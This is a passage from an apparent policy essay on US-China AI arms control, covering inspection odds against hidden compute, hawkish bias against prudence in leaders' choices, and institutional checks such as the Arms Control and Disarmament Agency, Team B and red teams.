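No method would catch every violation, so a leader has to ask how far ahead China could get before anyone noticed. Suppose inspections happen once a year and each has the same chance of finding a secret project. The average time before discovery, in years, is then 1 divided by that chance. If the project gains six months on the United States for every year it runs, its average gain by the time of discovery is six months divided by that chance.

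| Chance that a yearly inspection finds the project | Average time until discovery | Average lead at discovery | Chance of gaining a 12-month lead undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 30 months | 64% |
| 50% | 2 years | 12 months | 25% |
| 80% | 15 months | 7.5 months | 4% |

Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% cuts a cheater's average lead to a quarter of what it was. If the harm of being cheated is proportional to that lead, it also falls to a quarter. If being cheated had been four times as harmful as needless racing, it would now be equally harmful, and the highest acceptable risk of cheating under the threshold formula would rise from 20% to 50%. Inspection would also deter some cheating, so the risk itself would probably fall.

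Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding the project in a given year would together have a 66% chance, so governments don't need a single method that works 80% of the time. This is why Baker and colleagues recommend several separate layers of verification.

But the table's figures hold only if a project that escapes one inspection is no more likely to escape the next. In practice, a site hidden well enough to escape one inspection may escape later ones too. If there were a 20% chance that no inspection could ever find the site, the 4% in the last row would rise to 23%, and inspecting more often would hardly reduce it.

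The lead also depends on the size of the hidden site and on what the agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap a single training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If each hidden chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site would take the following times to reach those caps.

| Cap on a training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
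|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

A strict cap is therefore much easier to break in secret, though exceeding it slightly would not give the cheater much of a lead. To exceed the highest cap, a site of 10,000 chips would have to stay hidden for eight years. Even if each yearly inspection had only a 20% chance of finding the site, the chance of discovery within that time would be more than 80%. A site of 100,000 chips could exceed the cap before the first yearly inspection. Better training methods will also let a cheater do more with the same number of chips, so any cap that is safe today would need to fall over time, which would make it harder to enforce.

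### Would the checks protect a leader?

Inspection helped Reagan defend the INF Treaty, but gaps in monitoring gave opponents of SALT II something to attack. An AI agreement in 2027 could easily face the same attacks. Its supporters would rely on methods that engineers had tried on only a few racks of chips, and its critics could point out that about a million chips in China had no known owner. Those chips may be doing ordinary commercial work, but the American government couldn't prove it, just as the CIA couldn't prove in 1960 that the Soviet Union had no missiles in places that spy planes hadn't photographed.

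Software is also easier to hide than missiles. Inspectors who find a banned missile can watch its owner destroy it, but a government that agreed to delete a trained model could keep a copy of the file. Discovering a secret project would stop it from getting further ahead, but might not take away the lead it had already gained. Harack and colleagues assume that a cheater could also split training between many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They think verification could still work, but it would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

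The fear of exposing secrets could be harder to overcome. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some agreements, because the openness that proves a country is complying may also make it less secure. After the White House's accusations of Chinese AI theft, critics could easily attack a plan to let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. Chinese officials would have similar fears. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so the United States couldn't easily prove to China that an American chip contained no hidden spying device. Harack and colleagues prefer sensors outside the chip, partly because they are simpler and the two countries could build them together.

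Methods designed to protect secrets are also hard to explain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts inspecting nuclear weapons with inspecting AI. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors told missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts could check the result against an objective standard. No comparable measurement can establish that an AI system won't cause harm. Even if inspectors proved that China had stayed below a limit on computing, critics could still say the limit was set at the wrong level.

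A president can more easily reassure voters that a data centre is switched off than that a random sample of its records matched a cryptographic commitment. But switching data centres off is expensive and would create opponents among the companies and customers who depend on them. More sophisticated methods, such as sampling records, would let useful work continue, although they would be harder to defend in a television debate.

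Voters may not need to understand the verification methods if they trust someone who does, much as senators rely on defence specialists on arms treaties. An endorsement of the inspections by a former head of an intelligence agency might protect a president from blame better than a technical report would. But an honest specialist might refuse to endorse still unproven tools.

False alarms create another political problem. If inspectors investigated 20 suspicious events a year and 19 had innocent explanations, opponents could still say the agreement had produced 20 suspected violations. If the government kept the events secret until it had investigated, opponents could accuse it of covering up for China, as Senator Garn accused the US government of covering up Soviet violations of SALT. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand how long an investigation may take and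 which events they must publish.

### Partial checks and prepared responses

A leader has to compare imperfect inspection with having no agreement, though critics often compare it with perfect inspection. Without an agreement, China can build secret data centres without breaking any promise, and it has no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Supporters of SALT II could make the same case. This argument doesn't settle the matter for AI, because if the United States stops training new models, a hidden Chinese project may do more damage than it would if both countries were racing.

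A leader can limit the harm from being cheated by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. The United States could agree to leave some chips idle for six months while keeping them ready to use. If inspectors found a violation, or if China refused to let them in, American companies could resume work within days. At the rate assumed above, the pause would give China's secret project a lead of at most three months, which would be a setback but not a disaster. A short pause would reduce the risks from AI less than a longer one, but it would let both governments test their inspections before relying on them for anything larger.

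Refusing an inspection can count as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a country that won't cooperate as if it were cheating. A rule like this would help a leader politically, because voters can understand a refused inspection more easily than an anomaly in a chip's electricity use. The leader could also respond without first proving what the other country had refused to show.

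Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detecting violations but leave open Iklé's 1961 question of what should happen afterwards. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, offers one answer. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. They rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each could destroy the other's AI computers if the agreement collapsed. That threat might deter cheating, but a president who endorsed it would have to persuade voters to accept the risk of war over a disputed inspection. The president would also be leaving American data centres vulnerable to Chinese attack.

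A less drastic plan could commit the United States to resume training, stop chip sales and publish its evidence within a fixed time. As with the Joint Chiefs' conditions for the 1963 test ban, a president could then tell critics that he had prepared for Soviet-style cheating. This would probably protect him better from charges of naivety than claiming that China could not cheat, which a single violation would disprove. But no survey has tested how much inspections and a plan would protect a president if China broke an AI agreement.

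China's leaders would also need protection from suspicion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust and stresses that the available methods vary in maturity. Joint work could make it harder for hawks in Beijing to dismiss the tools as an American trap. But it may reassure American hawks less, since they might suspect that Chinese engineers would learn how to defeat the inspections they helped design.

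### Agreements that need little checking

Many agreements don't require such elaborate protection. Harack and colleagues estimated how well governments could verify different kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
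| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that the United States and China share news of emerging threats and ways to test AI for dangerous abilities, such as helping to discover new pathogens. If China held something back, the United States would lose little, because it would not have given up any of its own AI work in return. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September is similar. The main danger is that a good description of how to test for a dangerous ability could help someone produce it.

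The two leaders' later understanding on military AI is much harder to check. An inspector who examined a drone couldn't be sure which software it would use in a war, and neither military would want a rival inspecting its weapons. A president would struggle to defend a stricter version that required giving up a useful weapon for a promise nobody could verify.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using checks on chip exports to test methods that could later support an international agreement. This testing could begin before either government accepts limits on its own AI. The United States already has a reason to know where its exported chips are, so a president could fund the work without having to say that he trusts China. Chinese officials might be less willing to accept the same tools in a treaty if the United States had first used them to enforce its export restrictions.

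## Whether the hawkish tilt in AI policy is a bias or prudence

A president who turned down an AI agreement because inspectors might miss a hidden data centre could be acting out of prudence rather than paranoia or fear of voters. If a country could never regain a lost lead in AI, refusing a deal could be the right decision even if the other side would probably have complied.

### The case for prudence

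People who fear such a loss often have in mind a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological lead big enough for one power to dominate the world. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how a small lead might grow that large. Once AI systems can do AI research, they could build better systems, which would do the research faster still. A country a few months ahead at the start might soon have industry and weapons that no rival could match.

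A later president could call off a needless race but could not undo a Chinese victory of that kind. A leader who accepts this argument should want much stronger evidence of good faith than an ordinary treaty requires. If being cheated would do nine times the harm of needless racing, then under the threshold formula a deal is worth making only when the chance of cheating is below 10%. A leader who initially thinks China is as likely to cheat as to comply would need evidence that is more than nine times as likely to come from an honest rival as from a cheat. A public promise is much weaker evidence than that, because a cheat would make one too.

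In *Why Hawks Win*, Kahneman and Renshon (2007) call it "perfectly reasonable" to demand much better than even odds before believing a dangerous adversary's promises. But they argue that hawkish biases add further suspicion that nobody has thought through.

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces the argument's current popularity to two essays from 2024, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei. A congressional commission on China then recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Politicians in both parties make similar arguments. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called a "decisive lead" essential, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Chuck Schumer,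 quoted in Lawfare, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* makes one of the fullest cases that a hawkish policy is prudent. He thinks China is so uncooperative that near-equal capabilities would be dangerous, because each side would lower its standards to keep up. He also considers China's poor safety culture the most likely source of a catastrophe. So although he believes the dangers call for cooperation, he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can.

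Hawks can also point to past US policy towards China as a reason for caution. After the Cold War, American politicians largely assumed that a richer and more open Chinese economy would lead to a freer political system. The defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that this optimism was misplaced and that the United States was slow to recognise its mistake.

Some supporters of restraint accept part of the hawks' argument. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, but that he warned against the United States delaying alone.

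### Error management theory

Some evolutionary psychologists think that people have evolved to lean toward whichever mistake does less harm. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) illustrates this idea, called error management theory, with an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Jumping away from a stick wastes a little energy, while ignoring a snake could be fatal.

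Haselton and Nettle consider an animal that sees something that could be a stick or a snake. They suppose that sticks are nine times as common as snakes and that jumping away from a stick does one unit of harm. If ignoring a snake does 50 units of harm, the animal should jump even when a stick would be five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. The chance of a snake is then only about 2%, so the animal will nearly always be wrong, but it is still better off jumping. If snakes are rare and not very dangerous, it should lean towards assuming the object is a stick.

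*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) finds the same logic in many fields. Engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because a less sensitive alarm might miss a fire. The paper also cites Tetlock's 1998 argument that overestimating an enemy's aggression is a better mistake for a state than assuming the enemy is harmless and failing to deter an attack.

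If that is right, some hawkish biases may be useful. But Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people can misjudge which error is worse, and that a tendency suited to ancient dangers may do damage in modern conditions. They add that when two parties each adjust to the other's bias, both biases may grow. Unlike a false smoke alarm, arming against an imagined threat may help create a real one by giving a rival government a reason to arm.

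McKay and Efferson, in *The subtleties of error management*, point out that ordinary decision theory already recommends caution when one error is worse than the other, even for someone who holds no false beliefs. Error management theory adds something only when a false belief produces the caution. For example, an animal may overestimate the chance of a snake because it cannot weigh that chance separately from the harm of a bite. Governments can weigh probability and harm separately, so they have less need of a useful false belief.

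The blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* defends the illusions themselves, arguing that overconfidence can signal ability and so might help a country in a conflict as it helped our ancestors. A follow-up, *Disagreement Case Study*, compares this to the best salespeople, who believe in their product whatever its quality. A reader of the original post objected that a bias is a failure of accuracy, whether or not it brings success. By that standard, which is close to Kahneman and Renshon's, a leader could be biased about China and still choose the right policy.

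### The case for bias

Racing could also end in an irreversible disaster. According to Mateusz, developers in a hurry could lose control of a powerful system, a country that feared losing could attack first, or the winners could gain enough power to erode democracy at home. Delaney considers the related danger that China might sabotage American data centres rather than let the United States build superintelligence alone. He estimates about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will delay AI by at least six months.

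Mateusz also breaks the argument for racing into four claims:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
- Racing would still be its best choice after rivals reacted.

A leader who was 80% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, should be only 41% sure of the whole argument, though that might be enough to justify a race.

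Other critics doubt that the race has a winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It puts the American lead in AI models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, despite tighter export controls. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that putting AI to use and winning public trust matter more than computing power, and that China may be years ahead on both.

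A narrow lead can support either side of the debate. If neither country can stay ahead for long, falling behind does less harm. But a country that is only two months ahead would lose its lead sooner if its rival cheated.

Critics also question the evidence about China's aims. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, found that the congressional commission gave no evidence that China intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The technology specialist Alvin Wang Graylin calls the story of a race to AGI a "false narrative" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He says that only a minority of Chinese laboratories are pursuing AGI and that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release. Those checks cover political messaging as well as safety, so they are weak evidence that China would slow down to avoid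 an accident.

### Three sets of assumptions

Suppose that permanently losing the lead and causing a catastrophic accident would each do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from each error is then 1,000 units multiplied by the chance that it leads to disaster. The threshold formula gives these results for three invented sets of probabilities.

| Assumption | Chance that being cheated loses the lead for good | Chance that needless racing causes a catastrophic accident | Highest acceptable chance of cheating |
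|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the lead is the greater danger | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| An accident is the greater danger | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| The dangers are equal | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance that China would cheat should race if losing the lead is the greater danger, and otherwise accept the deal. If the leader puts the chance at 60%, they should accept the deal only if an accident is the greater danger. Below 20%, all three sets of assumptions favour the deal, and above 80%, they all favour racing.

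Raising both harms from 1,000 units to a million would not change the last column. The decision depends on how large the two dangers are relative to each other, so enormous stakes alone are not a reason to race. Two advisers who agree that the chance of cheating is 50% can disagree about the deal without either being biased. Delaney thinks reasonable people can differ greatly on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make advanced AI safe, and how much it matters whether America shares the future with China.

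The table assumes that American racing adds to the risk of an accident only if China would have held back. But two countries racing may be more dangerous than one. Suppose that racing against a China that cheats adds half as much accident risk as needless racing does. If the two dangers are equal, being cheated is then 50 units worse than racing, instead of 100, and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. If an accident is the greater danger, restraint becomes the better choice even if China is certain to cheat. Drexel would adjust the figures the other way, since he thinks a careless China in the lead would itself be likely to cause disaster.

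### When racing suits the leader but not the country

A leader can also judge the rival correctly, know that a deal would serve the country, and still refuse it out of self-interest. Kahneman and Renshon describe a similar problem among leaders who are losing a war. Giving up would end badly for them, and fighting on may not make their own fate worse, so they take risks that fall on their citizens. Research they cite suggests that people cling to a failing policy more when they decide in groups and when the person who chose it is still in charge, both of which are common in governments.

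The timing of the harm can have the same effect in AI. Suppose that being cheated on a deal and racing needlessly would each do 100 units of harm to the country. All the harm from being cheated would appear during the president's term, but only a fifth of the expected harm from needless racing would. A president who considers only that term compares 100 with 20, and refuses any deal with more than a 17% risk of cheating. At a 30% risk this president races, although the country would be better off with the deal. If China's leader reasons the same way, both countries end up in a race that neither needed. Better intelligence could correct a mistaken belief about the rival, but it wouldn't make the president count the harm that comes after the term.

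### Tests that do not depend on the stakes

Prudence, misjudgement and self-interest can all lead to the same refusal. They differ in what else an observer should expect to find.

| Evidence | If the leader is prudent | If the leader misjudges the rival | If the leader fears blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after good news about the rival | Softens if the news is strong enough | Stays hard because officials explain the news away | Stays hard although officials believe the news |
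| The leader's view after careful thought | Stays the same | May soften | Stays the same |
| Advisers who face no election | Similar to the leader | Similar to the leader | Less hawkish than the leader |
| The leader's private opinion | Matches the public one | Matches the public one | Favours deals the leader refuses in public |
| Cheap protection against accidents | The leader pays for it | The leader may or may not pay for it | The leader pays for it if voters would notice |

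A prudent leader may require strong evidence before trusting a rival, but shouldn't demand more each time the rival comes closer to providing it. British officials failed to meet this standard over Iraq when they did not reassess their intelligence after inspectors found very little.

The evidence about China in 2026 is mixed. In September, The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing had rejected an American-led plan to slow AI while releasing its own updated framework for managing AI risks. A technology analyst told the newspaper that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. But a country can reject a deal's terms without being untrustworthy. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States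 should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

A hawk who notices only the rejection and a dove who notices only the framework would both be reading the evidence selectively. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) recounts a reply to Kahneman and Renshon by the conservative writer Matthew Continetti, who said that doves take an adversary's docility at face value, just as hawks take its hostility.

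American policy has responded to evidence about AI technology. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. But nobody can say how Washington would react to evidence that China keeps its promises on AI, because China has not yet had a limit on AI development to comply with.

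*Shooting From the Hip*, a paper on deterrence, argues that the urge to deter an adversary usually comes from gut feeling, and that deliberation makes people more likely to consider cooperation. If the same is true of AI policy, some hawkishness is a reflex that would weaken with deliberation. But in one experiment Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who spent longer imagining other players' motives grew more suspicious. Thinking about a rival's motives may have a different effect from thinking about the drawbacks of each choice. AI policy also takes months of staff work, so gut feeling may matter less than in a sudden crisis.

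Experts who do not face election disagree with one another. NIPP criticised the Trump administration for being too soft on China and said its claim that a "decent peace" was possible had no substance. By contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control.

Fear of voters can't explain all hawkish advice, because people who don't face election also give it. But they may fear for their careers. Cerny and Truex surveyed China specialists, and about a quarter reported professional pressure. The experts who publish essays may also not be typical of experts in general. A fairer test would be to show the same draft agreement to serving politicians and retired officials, and ask both groups in confidence whether they would sign it.

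Kennedy secretly offered the Soviet Union a test ban with half the inspections he was demanding in public. He may have feared blame at home, but negotiators also try to get a better deal by hiding how much they would concede.

The heads of AI companies have been more open. Graylin describes an interview in which Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, said they would like to slow down but that China would not. Blaming China for the race might be sincere or a convenient excuse, but they said it publicly, so it doesn't reveal a hidden preference. Internal records could show whether Biden or Trump privately favoured limits on American AI, but historians may have to wait years for them.

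A leader who races because a permanent loss would be intolerable should also give something up to avoid an accident that does permanent harm. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the United States starts with ten times China's computing power. Delaney recommends research on verification because it would give governments the option of an agreement later, and he thinks this holds whether or not one favours racing. Drexel wants the United States to extend its lead, but he also wants it to continue some discreet diplomacy on AI safety.

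The American government did little of this in the first half of 2026. Ferguson reports that the federal centre responsible for AI standards had a budget of just $10 million. In May, Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models, telling reporters that "we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version that asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. The incident channel he later agreed with Xi was a further precaution, but it required little of the government. Private companies also spend on safety, so the federal budget understates the country's total effort.

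This record counts against the idea that American policy came from a careful weighing of two irreversible dangers. It is weaker evidence of a bias against China, because Trump has repeatedly dismissed the danger from AI itself, which would give him little reason to guard against an accident.

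## Offices and procedures that could correct one-sided judgement

A president who doubts that AI is dangerous is unlikely to ask for reasons to slow down, so someone else in government would have to supply them. For nuclear weapons, one American agency had that job for almost four decades.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, the same month that American intelligence agencies stopped believing in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. The Senate had passed the bill 73 to 14 and the House 290 to 54. The agency researched and negotiated arms agreements and helped to verify them. Its director was the president's principal adviser on arms control, but worked under the direction of the secretary of state and had no veto over new weapons.

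The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could argue for restraint, but presidents did not always follow its advice. In the 1960s, as Pulcini recounts in *Breaking the ONE*, its officials objected that a missile defence system would damage arms control and the talks on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the system, and in 1967 President Johnson announced a limited version. Presidents could also bypass the agency. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation to the first SALT talks while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled important points privately with the Soviet ambassador.

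Presidents chose the director, so the agency's outlook changed with them. Nixon appointed Fred Iklé, the strategist who had asked what to do after cheating was detected. Carter appointed Paul Warnke, a well-known dove, and 40 senators voted against also making him chief arms negotiator. That many votes would be more than enough to block a treaty, so an official advocate of restraint could himself become a political burden.

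The United States signed most of its major nuclear treaties while the agency existed. But presidents who wanted treaties were also the most likely to listen to it, so we can't tell from the record how many agreements it made possible.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on a treaty banning chemical weapons, Bill Clinton agreed to merge the agency into the State Department. Clinton presented the merger as a way to streamline government, but the timing suggests that it also helped to get the treaty to a vote. If so, he gave up an institution that supported future agreements in order to get a treaty ratified that the United States had already signed.

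The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed on 1 April 1999, and its last director, John Holum, became an under secretary of state. A State Department bureau that later handled verification had 141 employees in 2014, and the department dissolved it in July 2025. An under secretary still advises the president on arms control, but works within a department that balances arms control against many other aims.

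### Team B

In 1976 the government tried a second opinion instead of a permanent office. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers believed official estimates had understated the threat from Soviet missiles, as Albert Wohlstetter had argued publicly two years earlier. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted the board's request for a rival assessment, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

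Three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, studied the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. One examined Soviet air defences and another examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had already warned three times that the Soviets would overtake the United States.

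Pipes's panel concluded that the agencies had underestimated Soviet power and that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its forecasts proved far too high. It thought the Soviets might have 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, later judged that nearly all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

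Pipes maintained that later evidence had vindicated him. NIPP's *From the Archives 5.1* (2025) also defends the exercise, crediting it with exposing errors such as mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as Americans do. The political scientist Richard Betts offered a way to reconcile some of these views. He argued that Soviet plans for fighting a war were offensive, as Pipes said, but that Soviet leaders were also determined to avoid one.

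The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the procedure without deciding who was right about the Soviets. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that the outsiders on the technical panels had genuinely exchanged views with the government's analysts and improved the work. For the panel on Soviet objectives, however, the organisers had chosen people from only one part of the range of opinion, which settled the outcome in advance. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate critics. Someone then leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

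Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to get a bleaker estimate. But the committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate, so Team B's effect on policy is harder to establish than its bias.

A one-sided panel can do harm even when the original estimate is too low. Suppose the right figure for some risk is 30%, the agencies say 20%, and a panel of alarmed outsiders says 70%. A president who averages the two estimates gets 45%, which is further from the truth than the agencies' figure. The board had some reason to worry in 1976, since American intelligence had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for much of the 1960s, but it then chose reviewers who were likely to err in the opposite direction.

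### Multiple advocacy, devil's advocates and red teams

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed making a second opinion part of every major decision. He thought presidents should turn the quarrels inside their governments into a balanced debate. According to Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *Foreign Policy Decision Making*, this requires advisers who hold different views and have roughly equal influence, information, staff and skill at persuasion. The president must also take part, and there must be enough time to argue.

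Two people keep the debate fair. A senior aide, whom George called the custodian, watches for missing options and helps any side too weak to make its case. The president, acting as a magistrate, hears the arguments and decides. In a debate over AI limits, the custodian might notice that the adviser who favours racing has a large staff and daily intelligence briefings, while the one who favours a deal has neither.

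*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) contrasts two decisions on Vietnam. In 1954 Eisenhower had his advisers argue in front of him and decided against sending ground troops. In 1965 Johnson discouraged disagreement and escalated the war. The contrast favours open debate, but the two presidents faced different situations, and Eisenhower may have been more inclined to stay out whatever his advisers said.

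In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), Alexander George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped governments uncover avoidable errors, but that presidents had applied them too unevenly for a firm verdict. The custodian's role is especially hard to maintain. Moens's *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990) describes how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, began by brokering between other people's views and came to advocate his own.

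Ordinary disagreement among advisers is not enough to correct one-sided judgement. Jost and colleagues found some debate in 64% of a sample of 270 presidential meetings, and found that presidents had not systematically appointed advisers who were closer to their own level of hawkishness than the runners-up were. Yet across their full set of meetings, decisions were still more conflictual when hawks did more of the talking. A custodian would therefore have to watch who speaks and for how long, as well as who is in the room.

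A simpler method is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. Robert Kennedy suggested this to his brother after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Renshon and Renshon point out that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. Unlike a genuine dissenter, the advocate seldom looks for allies or tries to stop the plan. Presidents can also sidestep genuine dissenters. In 1980 Carter held the final meeting on a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran just after its one sceptic, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, had left town.

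Red teams are groups that criticise a plan or play the part of an adversary. The Pentagon has long used a version called the "murder board", in which experienced officers try to find enough flaws in a mission to cancel it. The planners of the Iranian hostage rescue skipped this step to keep the mission secret. The mission failed disastrously, and the official inquiry named the lack of independent review as a possible cause. A single failure can't show that a murder board would have prevented it, but leaders deciding on secret AI programmes would be tempted to skip review for the same reason.

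Teaching people about their biases has had mixed results. Renshon and Renshon describe an experiment in which participants read about the attribution error and then made it anyway. In another, by Philip Tetlock, people made the error much less often if they were told beforehand that they would have to justify their judgements, but telling them afterwards made little difference. Training negotiators about overconfidence led them to concede more, but asking them to consider the other side's perspective made them more overconfident and less willing to concede. Doves' common advice to see a dispute from the rival's perspective may therefore backfire.

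### Five designs for decisions about AI

These results suggest that governments should build checks into the decision and announce them in advance. The table lists five possible checks. Most are adapted from other fields, and applying them to AI agreements is an inference that nobody has tested.

| Design | What it mainly addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts of a rival's behaviour | Misjudgement | Tetlock and Mellers proposed scoring for intelligence in general |
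| A required estimate of how the rival would respond to an offer of restraint | Misjudgement | Inferred from Friedman's survey of officials |
| Responsibility shared with Congress | Unequal blame | Slotkin proposed a joint committee on AI safety |
| Expiry dates and automatic responses to cheating | Unequal blame and tilted policy | Arms treaties often expire; Iklé argued for prepared responses |
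| Reviews of deals refused as well as deals broken | Unequal blame | Inferred from Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust experiment |

**Scored forecasts.** Analysts could forecast whether, by a fixed date, China will report a certain kind of incident through the new channel or tighten its rules on releasing models. Someone would later compare the forecasts with what happened. A hawkish bias would show up as repeated predictions of hostile acts that China did not commit.

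Showing that analysts overestimate hostility takes many forecasts. Suppose they give each of 10 hostile acts a 30% chance. If one or none happens, they may just have been unlucky, since that would occur about 15% of the time even if their forecasts were sound. If they make 50 such forecasts and seven or fewer acts happen, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance is below 1%. These percentages hold only if the acts are unrelated, but one crisis could set off several. Publishing the forecasts immediately would tell Beijing what Washington expects, so a government might keep them secret and publish only the scores.

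Before refusing a deal with China, or deciding not to offer one, a president could be required to ask the intelligence agencies how likely China would be to accept it and keep it. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that intelligence agencies often paid most attention to the least likely Soviet action, a nuclear attack, and less to Soviet intentions. Requiring an estimate would at least make analysts consider whether China might cooperate.

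Friedman found that officials tend to overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about, so the agencies should ask one group how likely China is to cheat and another how likely it is to comply. If the first group says 45% and the second says 65%, the answers add up to 110%, and dividing 45 by 110 lowers the estimate of cheating to about 41%. If the United States never made the offer, nobody could check that estimate's accuracy, but it would still be on record. A president who refused a deal with a low estimated risk would then have to explain why being cheated would be so much worse than racing.

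**Shared responsibility.** When leaders of both parties approve an agreement, neither party can easily call the other naive if China breaks it. Suppose a president expects 400 units of blame for being cheated and 100 for racing needlessly. If sharing responsibility halves the blame for being cheated, the highest risk of cheating the president would accept rises from 20% to 33%.

But sharing responsibility can also protect leaders from blame for hawkish errors, as John Kerry's vote for the Iraq war helped to protect Bush. If Congress also endorses racing, and the president's blame for both errors falls by half, the threshold stays at 20%. A joint committee like the one Slotkin proposed would therefore reduce the hawkish tilt only if it shared responsibility for agreements more than for racing. Its members could also demand concessions for their support, as defence specialists in the Senate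 did with arms treaties.

An agreement that lapses after a year unless both sides renew it limits how long a leader can be stuck with bad terms, but it also gives opponents a chance each year to end a good agreement. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the agreement has a 33% chance of surviving five renewals.

An automatic response, such as resuming training when inspectors confirm a violation, spares a leader the kind of decision that hurt Obama, who stayed in the INF Treaty while Russia was violating it. It may also deter cheating if it leaves the cheat worse off. But a false alarm could trigger it too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest rival in 5% of years, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years is about 40%. The automatic step could therefore be an immediate extra inspection, with training resuming only if the rival refuses it or the inspectors find a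 breach.

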